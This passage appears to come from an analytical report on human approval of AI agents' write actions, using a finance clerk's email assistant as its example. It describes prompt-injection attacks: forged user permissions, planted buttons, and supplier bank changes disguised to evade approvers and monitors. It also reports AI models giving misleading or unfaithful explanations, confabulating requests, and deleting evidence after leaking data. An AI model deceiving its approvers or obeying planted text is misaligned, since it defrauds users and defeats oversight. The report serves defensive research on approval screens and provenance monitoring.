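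The detectors saw only the emails, which did not show what the recipient had authorised, so they could not verify the claim of authority. A human approver would face the same difficulty, although the researchers did not test people on these emails.

### The assistant's own explanation

The assistant can explain a proposed change when the approver asks, or the screen can include a reason automatically. In both cases, the model that proposed the change writes the reason, using the same context. If planted text in that context steered the proposal, it can also influence the reason.

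Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an attack on an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model. In its reasoning about a simple version of the attack, the model identified the email as a prompt injection. An automated attacker then added a forged earlier message from the user to the email, and the model treated the forged permission as something the user had "explicitly stated". An approver who read that reasoning would read that the user had asked for the action, when the only evidence was the attacker's email.

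The mistake was common in the test. The attacker could try up to 45 emails in each of 150 scenarios, and it got the assistant to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of them. That figure is weak evidence about today's models, but the way the explanation went wrong doesn't depend on the success rate. Once a model accepts a forged permission as genuine, it can report its reasoning accurately and still mislead the approver.

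Planted text can also supply a reason that fits the task. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was collecting negative reviews from a website. An attacker had placed a false policy announcement with a "Click here" button among the reviews. The model reasoned that it had to click the button to read the full reviews, and clicked it. Someone checking that explanation against the task would probably find it sensible.

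A model's reasoning may also leave out what influenced it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They also gave each model evidence of the user's own views. Sometimes this was in the user's message, and sometimes the same text arrived through a tool, as an email or a set of notes would. The researchers then looked at the answers that followed the user's views and measured how often the reasoning acknowledged a decision to do so:

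VCR = P(reasoning states the decision | answer follows the preference)

In all 15 models, the rate was lower for text from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Telling them to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in only seven models.

The study used preferences, not planted instructions, and examined the models' private reasoning instead of explanations written for an approver. The results still matter for a workspace assistant because almost everything it reads arrives through tools. An approver can't assume an email had no influence just because the assistant's reasoning doesn't mention it.

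A model can even invent a request. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, a 2026 paper, a user asked a small model for a haiku about a quark, but the experimenters had given the model a false belief that the topic was antibiotics. When they warned it about the true topic, it invented a correction, reasoning that the user had first asked about a quark and then changed the topic to antibiotics. The experiment shows only that a model can produce this kind of false history, because the experimenters implanted the belief and the model was far smaller than those in commercial assistants.

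Michael and Roesner had a similar problem with the Claude chatbot, a commercial product. When they asked why it had created an email draft without approval, it answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. That may be true, but they could not confirm it without access to the product's internal workings.

An assistant's explanation can still help if it is obviously wrong, such as one that cites a courier's email as the reason for changing a packaging supplier's account. A plausible explanation is much weaker evidence, because an attack can produce one too. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed a display that uses recorded events and ignores the agent's account of its actions.

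### How much the screen can reveal

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much an approver can learn from a screen. In terms of odds, it is:

odds(planted | screen) = odds(planted) × P(screen | planted) / P(screen | normal)

The first term on the right is the odds, before anyone looks at the screen, that a proposed change is planted. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often this screen would appear under attack than in normal work. A ratio of 1 means the screen provides no evidence either way.

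Suppose an attacker planted 2 of every 1,000 bank account changes that an assistant proposes, so the prior odds that a change is planted are 2 to 998. Suppose also that unfamiliar banks are five times as common among planted changes as among normal ones. When the manager sees that a new account is at an unfamiliar bank, the odds rise to 10 to 998, or a chance of about 1%. If the manager rejected every such change, about 99 of every 100 rejections would be mistakes.

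Software that detects break-ins on computer networks has the same difficulty. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) argues that false alarms are the limiting factor for such software, because when attacks are rare, even a small false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the problem remains and that people still don't clearly understand how low the rate needs to be.

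An attacker can make a planted change harder to detect by imitating normal ones. If they learn that unfamiliar banks attract attention, they can open an account at a common one. They can also use the usual format and change only one supplier's details. Each adjustment moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1. At exactly 1, the chance that the change is planted is 0.2%, the same as before the manager looked. Reading the screen more carefully would not help then, because nothing on it would distinguish the attack from ordinary work.

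The attacker can't always achieve this, since the money has to go to an account they control. But an approver can rarely tell much about an account's owner from the account number alone.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a related result for AI agents. They consider two possible states of the world, w⁺, in which an action is appropriate, and w⁻, in which an attacker has made the same action look appropriate. If the agent observes exactly the same things in both, it must carry out the action with the same probability p in both. Its two possible errors therefore always add up to 1:

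P(carry out | w⁻) + P(block | w⁺) = p + (1 − p) = 1

The proof also applies when the decision-maker is a person. A manager who approved 90% of the changes that looked like this one would approve 90% of the planted ones and block 10% of the legitimate ones. A stricter manager would approve fewer planted changes but would also block more legitimate ones.

The result applies only when the two states look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that every system has such a pair, and they point out that further verification can remove the ambiguity.

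Adding the right fact to the screen can also help. In the invented example, suppose the screen now shows that the account number came from an outside email. This is true of 95% of planted changes and 1% of normal ones, so the likelihood ratio is 95. In every 1,000 changes, 1.9 planted ones and about 10 normal ones will have this origin. If the rest of the screen provides no evidence, a change with this origin has about a 16% chance of being planted.

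| What the manager can see | Likelihood ratio | Chance the change is planted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that distinguishes an attack | 1 | 0.2% |
| An unfamiliar bank | 5 | 1% |
| An account number from an outside email | 95 | 16% |
| Both, if the two facts are independent | 475 | 49% |

At 16%, about five in six of these changes would be legitimate, so the manager should investigate them instead of automatically rejecting them. Checking 12 changes in every 1,000 is manageable and would cover almost all the planted ones.

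The benefit depends heavily on how suppliers normally send the firm new bank details. The 1% figure would make sense if they usually used a secure website, but the clerk asked the assistant to take updates from email. If 60% of normal changes also came from outside emails, learning that a change came from one would raise the estimated chance of an attack only from 0.2% to about 0.3%.

A more specific fact, such as the email coming from someone other than the supplier, would separate the two groups better. An attacker who knew about this check could send the email from an address that resembled the supplier's or break into the supplier's own mailbox.

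### Does the cause matter if the effect is visible?

A sceptic could reply that approvers should judge the change itself, wherever it came from. The manager can accept the new account if it belongs to the packaging supplier, even if a stranger's email prompted the update, and should reject it if it doesn't, even if the assistant simply made a mistake. On this view, approvers need only a screen that shows the complete effect of an action.

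This works when the approver can check the value against an independent source. Advice on business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or colleague by email, already recommends such checks. A 2024 FBI alert advises using a second channel to verify requests to change account information. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* page recommends that people look up a company's telephone number themselves. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* advises confirming new payment details directly with the vendor.

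A telephone call to the supplier works just as well against a planted instruction. Suppose suppliers confirm 98% of their genuine changes and carelessly confirm 1% of planted ones. If 2 in every 1,000 changes are planted, only about one in 49,000 confirmed changes would be planted. If the supplier does not recognise the new account, the manager should stop the change, whether the cause was an attack, a typing error or confusion at the supplier's office.

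A call takes far longer than pressing a button, so a firm could reasonably require one for bank accounts but not for every new phone number or calendar entry.

In other cases, the approver doesn't know there is anything to check. If the manager phoned the auditor about report.csv, the auditor could confirm the address and might well be expecting a report, but neither answer would reveal that the file contained rows the user had told the agent not to send. To discover that, the manager would need to compare the file with the user's restriction, and would have no reason to do so if the approval screen omitted it.

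Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and claims the department head has approved it. The employee, amount and account could all be correct even if that claim was false. An approver who saw only the payment might assume somebody had already checked the claim, while one who saw that the proposal relied on it could ask the department head. Knowing the cause is useful even to an approver who cares only about the effect, because it can show which fact needs checking.

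Automated checks on a tool call have a similar weakness. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes a system that uses ordinary code to check each call against a fixed policy. The code blocked data theft and unauthorised changes, but it could not stop the agent from putting false information in a report or a phishing link in an email when the agent was allowed to write the report or send the email. In one type of attack, these permitted but harmful writes occurred in 23.1% of runs, and the paper concludes that checking the calls' arguments more thoroughly would not reduce them. Asking a person to approve only the most severe actions added no protection, because the code had already blocked all of those.

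The paper rates the average harm of the remaining writes at 0.69 out of 10 because they used tools with low severity ratings. A low rating may be reasonable for an internal report that nobody relies on, but it would be badly wrong for a tool that edits supplier records the firm later uses to make payments.

The cause also matters after the approver has decided. Suppose the manager phones the packaging supplier and rejects the bank account, but assumes the assistant misread a number. If the manager knew that an attacker had steered the assistant, they should be more suspicious of every other change from the same run, including ones that look routine. Without knowing this, they may approve those changes as usual. The courier's notice also stays in the mailbox, where the assistant can read it again the next time the clerk asks for an update.

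## How well do people judge the actions they are asked to approve?

In the two experiments closest to a real approval step, people accepted between 24% and 86% of harmful actions. The experiments differed in what the screen showed, how common harmful requests were and how many requests each person had already handled. Other studies, which tested whether people notice an AI agent's mistakes, help to explain why approvers miss harmful actions.

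### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a fuller approval screen leads to better decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer accepted or rejected 12 actions that an agent proposed in scenarios about email and calendars, shared documents, or purchasing. Six of the 12 actions were harmful. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total.

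The first screen gave only a short description of the action, like a conventional approval request. The second added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's consequence. In the auditor case, for example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

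| Screen | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

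People can approve fewer harmful actions simply by rejecting more of everything, and the volunteers with fuller screens did reject slightly more legitimate actions. Psychologists separate strictness from the ability to tell two things apart with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of legitimate actions approved) − z(share of harmful actions approved)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Someone who approved harmful and legitimate actions at the same rate would have a d′ of 0. The study's pooled counts give a d′ of 1.26 for the short description, and 1.45, 1.60 and 1.77 for the three fuller screens. So the volunteers with more information were stricter, but also better at telling harmful actions from legitimate ones.

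Adding facts accounted for most of the improvement, reducing unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. The first two screens left out the user's instructions, and two-thirds of the harmful actions were cumulative violations, so volunteers using those screens often had to guess. The 55.0% rate is therefore a better estimate for a finance manager who receives a bare request than for the clerk who set the task.

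The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjusting for task type and length, decision order, and differences between people and scenarios. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes no effect. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 90% chance that the rearrangement helps at all.

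The volunteers also decided about five seconds faster with the fourth screen than with the log. But when a violation depended on several linked steps, they approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with each screen. Both screens took at least twice as long to use as the short description, and the volunteers rated them as much more demanding.

The study has other weaknesses. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. They also do not state that they assigned the screens at random, so the four groups may have differed from the start. Half of the requests were harmful, and participants who noticed this had good reason to read each one closely. In office work, a finance manager might go months without seeing an attack.

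The volunteers' strictness would also be hard to sustain. If 2 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, approvers who performed as the volunteers did with the fourth screen would reject about 141 legitimate requests along with one or two harmful ones. An office would probably press its approvers to approve more requests, and they would then approve more harmful ones too.

### Noticing that an assistant has gone wrong

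In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) avoided giving people a reason to expect an attack. They paid 303 people on the research website Prolific to do office and everyday tasks with AI assistants. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or replying to email. Every task included an attack on the assistant. For example, a hidden note in a CV changed the assistant's ranking of the candidates, and a malicious email made it send private information in a reply and then delete the evidence.

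Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The rate was 8.6% with only a warning at the start of the session, 20.0% with a small reminder next to every answer, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the assistant's output was suspicious and stayed until the participant acknowledged it.

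Therefore, even when the interruption came at the right moment, three-quarters of the attacks went unreported or three-quarters of the participants reported nothing odd, depending on how the researchers counted. A real product would also struggle to time the alert this well, because it would first have to recognise the suspicious output.

The study did not test whether participants would accept or reject a staged write, so these figures are not unsafe approval rates. Participants mostly received finished work, such as a ranking, a medical report or a travel recommendation, and the email assistant sent its reply by itself. With an approval request, users at least know they have a decision to make. Participants also reported their doubts after the tasks, so some may have forgotten them, and others may have become suspicious only because they were asked.

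The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The text describes three groups of about 100 people, but the tables give 183, 60 and 60. Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants as having perceived an attack, about twice the share that the other percentages imply. Perhaps the percentages count tasks, and the 85 are people who noticed something in at least one task. The order of the three warnings is plausible, but the exact rates need confirmation.

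The effect of the alert varied widely between tasks. In the web search task, the share of people who noticed a problem was 9.8% with the initial warning and 50% with the alert. In the email task, which is closest to a workspace assistant's job, the shares were 9.3% and 15%. Li and colleagues suggest that an interruption helps when people can easily check what is wrong, which they could do with a search result but not with a mailbox. An approval screen that tells the finance manager to be careful may not help much if the manager has no quick way to find out who owns the account.

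### Do experts do better?

People with advanced IT or coding skills noticed attacks less often than other participants under all three kinds of warning. With the initial warning, the rates were 6.8% for experts and 9.6% for everyone else. When an assistant recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and argue that experts concentrate on the quality of the output and trust the process that produced it.

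The evidence for this paradox is thin. The researchers report no significance tests for these comparisons, and the rates for the initial warning correspond to about 5 of 69 experts and 11 of 114 others, a gap that chance could easily produce. They did find a statistically significant difference by education, though an advanced degree is not the same as expertise in the task. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed attacks 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for people with less education.

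*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that more skilled programmers fixed more of a coding agent's mistakes. The 36 participants wrote short Python programs with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Self-rated beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

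The two results may be compatible. The programmers knew they had to deliver correct code and could test it, whereas Li's participants had no reason to look for an attack. Expertise may help mainly when people are already looking for an error. The finance manager's knowledge of a supplier's usual bank protects the firm only if something on the screen prompts the manager to use it.

### Checking the wrong thing

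Approvers can also miss a problem even when they check conscientiously. Each participant in the programming study did six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the supplied automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. The researchers obtained usable results for 71 of these tasks.

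Participants did extra checks in 65 of the 71 tasks but fixed the defect in only 28. In 23 tasks, their extra checks were too general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks, they examined a risk related to the requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They failed to understand that evidence in five tasks, and in four others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

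One task involved a program that added up a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. It handled cancelled charges correctly, so testing one would have seemed sensible but would not have revealed the mistake. A participant could find the mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

A finance manager could make the same kind of mistake by checking that a new account number has the right number of digits and belongs to a real bank. Both checks are reasonable, but an attacker's account would pass them.

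The comparison is limited because Dissanayake and colleagues studied accidental defects, not attacks. Their participants could also run and edit the code, while an approver usually has fewer ways to investigate.

People also miss errors when they can see each step an agent took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays a record of its actions. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

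Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. The mistake would have been easy to see in the browser.

The second study compared ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. This is a problem for any screen that relies on showing the agent's steps, because the steps of an attack can also fit the task.

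### Confidence

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around the list that had worked best. It marked each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the original display, and half the answers were wrong.

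When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. Judging by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

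The size of the increase is uncertain because there were so few decisions, but the display is a plausible reason for it. The researchers had marked the requirements according to the agent's reasoning, so participants saw a green tick next to any requirement the agent had mistakenly recorded as met. The researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

Hossain and colleagues had a better result with their fourth screen, which arranged recorded events by consequence and gave no verdict on whether an action was safe. They measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, so a lower score is better. The score was 0.143 for this screen and 0.164 for the log. This suggests that a clearer display need not cause overconfidence, although the difference is small and the study did not test incorrect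 summaries.

In the programming study, participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning sign. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 tasks in which they failed to fix a silent defect. Time was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks in which participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so the difference does not show that slower checking finds more errors.

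Li and colleagues also found no relationship between how confident people were at the start and how often they noticed an attack. The rates were 8.9% for people with lower confidence and 8.0% for people with higher confidence, so a firm shouldn't use an approver's confidence to decide which approvals need a second look. Many participants who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the attack trusted AI assistants more afterwards, and some explained that the warnings made the system seem safer.

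### Habituation and approval fatigue

The experiments with agents are short, but an approver may see similar requests every working day. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something a person encounters repeatedly. Developers often call it approval fatigue when people stop reading each approval request and accept it out of habit.

The habit can form in other software. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that made it clear the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. The researchers had evidence that politeness by itself slightly increased consent, but they suggest this was outweighed because years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept similar-looking dialogs without thinking. People could therefore approve a request that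 resembles a routine software notice without thinking, even the first time they see it.

This was a large experiment on people using real software, but it did not measure how often habit leads to harm, because consenting to a privacy tool's terms isn't necessarily a mistake. Browser security warnings are a closer comparison, because ignoring one can put a person at risk. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt as finding that how well these warnings work depends strongly on their design, so habituation doesn't make every warning useless.

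Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse as agents become more capable. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation", which holds that the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its human operator has when something goes wrong. They add that a user who supervises an agent must pursue a goal while looking for reasons to stop. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but it gives a reason to consider a separate approver, who has less interest in finishing the task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who do this work to protect their attention.

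### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. Such high rates are often a sign of approval fatigue, but they don't prove it, because a careful person should also accept nearly all requests if nearly all of them are safe.

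Suppose a share h of requests are harmful, and approvers accept a share u of the harmful ones and a share b of the safe ones. The overall approval rate is:

share approved = h × u + (1 − h) × b

If 2 in every 1,000 requests are harmful and approvers accept 97% of the safe ones, the overall approval rate is 96.8% for approvers who catch every harmful request and 97.0% for those who catch none. This difference is too small for a firm to tell the two groups apart by their approval rates.

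Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't accept everything they see. But people may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore doesn't measure how much less carefully they read permission requests.

To measure u directly, researchers have to include requests they know are harmful. For one such study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. At one point in each session, the text of an ordinary permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run the command.

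Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command, and the rest approved it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

The decline fits habituation, but it may also reflect which people reached the later requests. Anthropic does not state whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, people who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth one, and they might have missed the command wherever it appeared.

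The testers also risked little, because they were working in a test environment and not in their own projects. Anthropic published the study to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. Even so, 910 of 1,053 people approved something a careful reader should have stopped.

The unsafe approval rate among Anthropic's testers was much higher than the 55.0% Hossain and colleagues found with their simplest screen. One reason may be that the testers saw a single dangerous request among many ordinary ones, while half of the requests in the other study were harmful. The participants, tasks and screens also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the rarity of dangerous requests.

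Neither rate transfers directly to the finance manager. The manager may review only three changes from the clerk's assistant, so fatigue has little time to build up, and would be accountable for a mistake involving real money. But the manager often can't tell from the request itself that an account number is false, whereas a careful reader can recognise a dangerous command that way.

People who tire of requests can also turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. The 97% figure covers only the requests people still receive.

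### Keeping approvers alert

A visible mistake can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Some tasks in the programming study contained an obvious error that caused the automatic checks to fail. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, a manager who caught a false bank account might examine the next change closely, then go back to checking less carefully after one legitimate update.

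Feedback may have a more lasting effect. Halfway through the study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this and 18 of 35 afterwards. They did extra checks in about 92% of the tasks in both halves, but the later checks were more likely to lead them to the defect. Practice with the tasks could also explain this improvement, since the study had no comparison group without feedback.

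Li and colleagues recommend training people with simulated attacks. Among the people who noticed an attack after seeing the reminders or alerts, more than 90% said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers did not test whether they caught more attacks later. People who noticed nothing were less likely to plan any change, though they may need the training most.

A firm could combine the two ideas by occasionally adding a harmful-looking test proposal to an approver's queue and having software block it whatever the approver decides. Some of the tests would have to be plausible changes, such as a new account number that the approver could discover was false only by calling the supplier. The results would let the firm estimate its unsafe approval rate, and telling approvers what they missed might improve their checks. These experiments lasted at most one session per participant,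 so they can't show how often a firm would need to repeat the tests to keep a finance manager calling suppliers.

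## Can the approval screen show where a write came from?

A system can find what caused a write in two ways. It can record the sources of every file and value while the assistant works, or it can rerun the assistant with the suspect text removed or weakened and check whether it still proposes the write. Both methods have done well in tests, but both have trouble with a request like the clerk's, in which the assistant is supposed to take new details from other people's emails.

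### Recording ancestry

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call an agent makes, including its exact arguments, the files it involves and its effects. The monitor uses these records to build a provenance graph. A link in the graph shows that one item came from another, that the agent copied an item somewhere, or that the agent gave someone access.

The central rule covers new files. If the agent writes a file z′ using the inputs z₁ to z_k, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

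L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

L(z) is the set of sources behind an item z, and ⊇ means that the new file's sources include at least everything on the right. The rule is deliberately cautious and counts a file as a descendant of an input even if the agent copied nothing from that input. In the auditor example, report.csv inherits the raw invoice rows as a source, as would any later file the agent made from report.csv.

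Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor combines the action with its history and compares the result with the user's restrictions. It returns "unknown" if the records are incomplete, "violation" if the combined effect breaks a restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. Without the "unknown" verdict, the monitor could treat a gap in the records as a clean history.

In the supplier example, the assistant read sixty emails before it staged three writes. If all sixty count as inputs, the sources for the new bank account number include the courier's notice, which is what the finance manager needs to know. But they also include the newsletter and 58 other emails, and the harmless telephone number and address have the same sixty sources. The verdict would probably be "allowed" for all three writes, since the clerk asked for updates from the week's email and set no restriction on bank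 details.

A firm could decide the verdict in advance with a standing rule, for instance that a supplier's bank details may come only from that supplier. To apply the rule, the monitor would have to trace the account number to a specific email, so it would need to record sources for each value instead of for each file.

### Testing the monitor

Hossain and colleagues tested whether their monitor finds violations without human help. They wrote 36 pairs of attacked and harmless scenarios, using 12 for development and keeping 24 for testing. For one test, they scripted 120 moments when an agent was about to break a restriction and 120 matching harmless ones.

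The monitor raised an alert at 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. At the harmless moments, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

In another test, two agents did the tasks themselves. With the monitor off, the system approved every action, as a completely inattentive approver would. With it on, the system blocked any action the monitor judged to be a violation or unknown.

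| Agent | Monitor | Unsafe effects in 120 attacked runs | Tasks completed in 120 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 52 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | On | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 7 | 106 |

The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to see which mattered. Without the links between files and their sources, it detected only 60.0% of cumulative violations. Without the user's restrictions, it detected 37.5% and raised three times as many false alerts, so a general warning about sensitive actions is a poor substitute for the user's own restrictions.

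Incomplete records reduced detection of cumulative violations to 63.8%. The system also blocked unknown cases, so few extra attacks got through, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%. This matters for a firm whose assistant works across several vendors' products, some of which may not report what the assistant does. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to the approver with a statement of what is missing.

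The results are good evidence that ancestry is useful, but weak evidence about how often the monitor would work in an office. Both agents use small open models with about eight billion parameters. The 240 scripted moments consist of five variants of each scenario, so they aren't all separate cases. When the researchers added a fixed set of attacks designed to evade the monitor, detection of cumulative violations fell to 75.0%. They did not test attackers who could keep revising their attempts.

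Half of the scripted moments were violations, which also makes the alerts look more reliable than they would be in practice. If 2 of every 1,000 proposed actions were harmful and the monitor performed as well as it did on the scripted moments, it would raise about 43 alerts per 1,000 actions, and fewer than two would be correct.

### When everything has the same ancestor

Labels tend to spread when a system cautiously assumes that anything the assistant writes may draw on anything it has read. Security researchers call data tainted if it derives from an untrusted source. Once an assistant has read one outside email, everything it writes afterwards may count as tainted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion", the point at which every item carries every label and the labels are useless.

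*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in a simulation without a language model. The researchers generated thousands of artificial tasks with up to 20 tool calls each, divided the calls among several agents, and marked some calls as sources of sensitive data. An agent that received a marked item kept the mark for the rest of the task. The researchers then counted the calls that introduced the mark or were made by an agent carrying it.

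The mark spread less when agents could communicate directly, because fewer of them had to pass on data they did not need. It also spread less with more agents, or when a few agents handled all the sensitive calls. Even the best arrangement could not prevent the spread. The simulation's marks stood for sensitivity, but a mark for untrusted content would spread the same way.

A workspace assistant could borrow the idea by processing each email in a separate session that sees only the clerk's request and that email. Then only one email, instead of sixty, could have influenced each proposed change. This would work for the supplier updates, but not for a task that requires comparing emails.

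Another approach records where each value came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) has the agent attach a pointer to the source of each argument in every tool call, and removes the pointers before the tool runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends a chain that connects sources, arguments, results and the later steps that use them. With such pointers, the screen could link the bank account number to the courier's notice, and the telephone number to the stationery supplier's email.

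If the assistant cites a source for a write, the citation needs checking, because planted text could lead the assistant to cite the wrong email. The check is easy for an account number because the assistant must copy the digits exactly. Ordinary code can search everything the assistant read and list every place the digits appear.

### Influence without copying

Exact matching fails when the assistant rewrites what it read. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, reworded in polished language. The memo reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment without repeating the note's wording. In another example, a search result describes a false compliance procedure, and the agent sends its work to an outside address instead of running it as code. The attacker's text determines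 which tool the agent uses, but it doesn't have to appear in what the agent sends.

The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, detects rewritten content by comparing the meaning of the source and the output. If it finds no match, it removes or alters the source and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. It also records the chain of sources behind anything the agent stores in memory, so it can still trace a note saved on Monday when another session uses it on Thursday.

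On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Both rates may be lower on other researchers' data. NeuroTaint examines a run after it ends, which is too late to stop an immediate write, but a staged write leaves time for the analysis before anyone decides.

Tracking only the inputs that matter reduces clutter but can miss a relevant source. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels in tests of an agent running on Qwen3 8B, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Keeping every possible source makes misses less likely. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives a checking program all the records that might have contributed to an outgoing message, so it can recognise a paraphrase or coded reference that would look innocent in the message alone.

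An approval screen could display only the sources with a demonstrated connection to the write, while the system keeps the write's complete ancestry in its records and shows the rest on request. If the monitor keeps too many sources, it can still rank them, but it can't display one it has lost.

### Running the step again

The other way to find a cause is to work out what the assistant would have done if the suspect text could not have directed it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that does this each time an agent proposes a tool call.

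AttriGuard first holds the call. A language model then rewrites the content the agent has read, keeping the facts but weakening anything that sounds like an instruction. It turns structured data that resembles a tool call into ordinary prose and changes "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.

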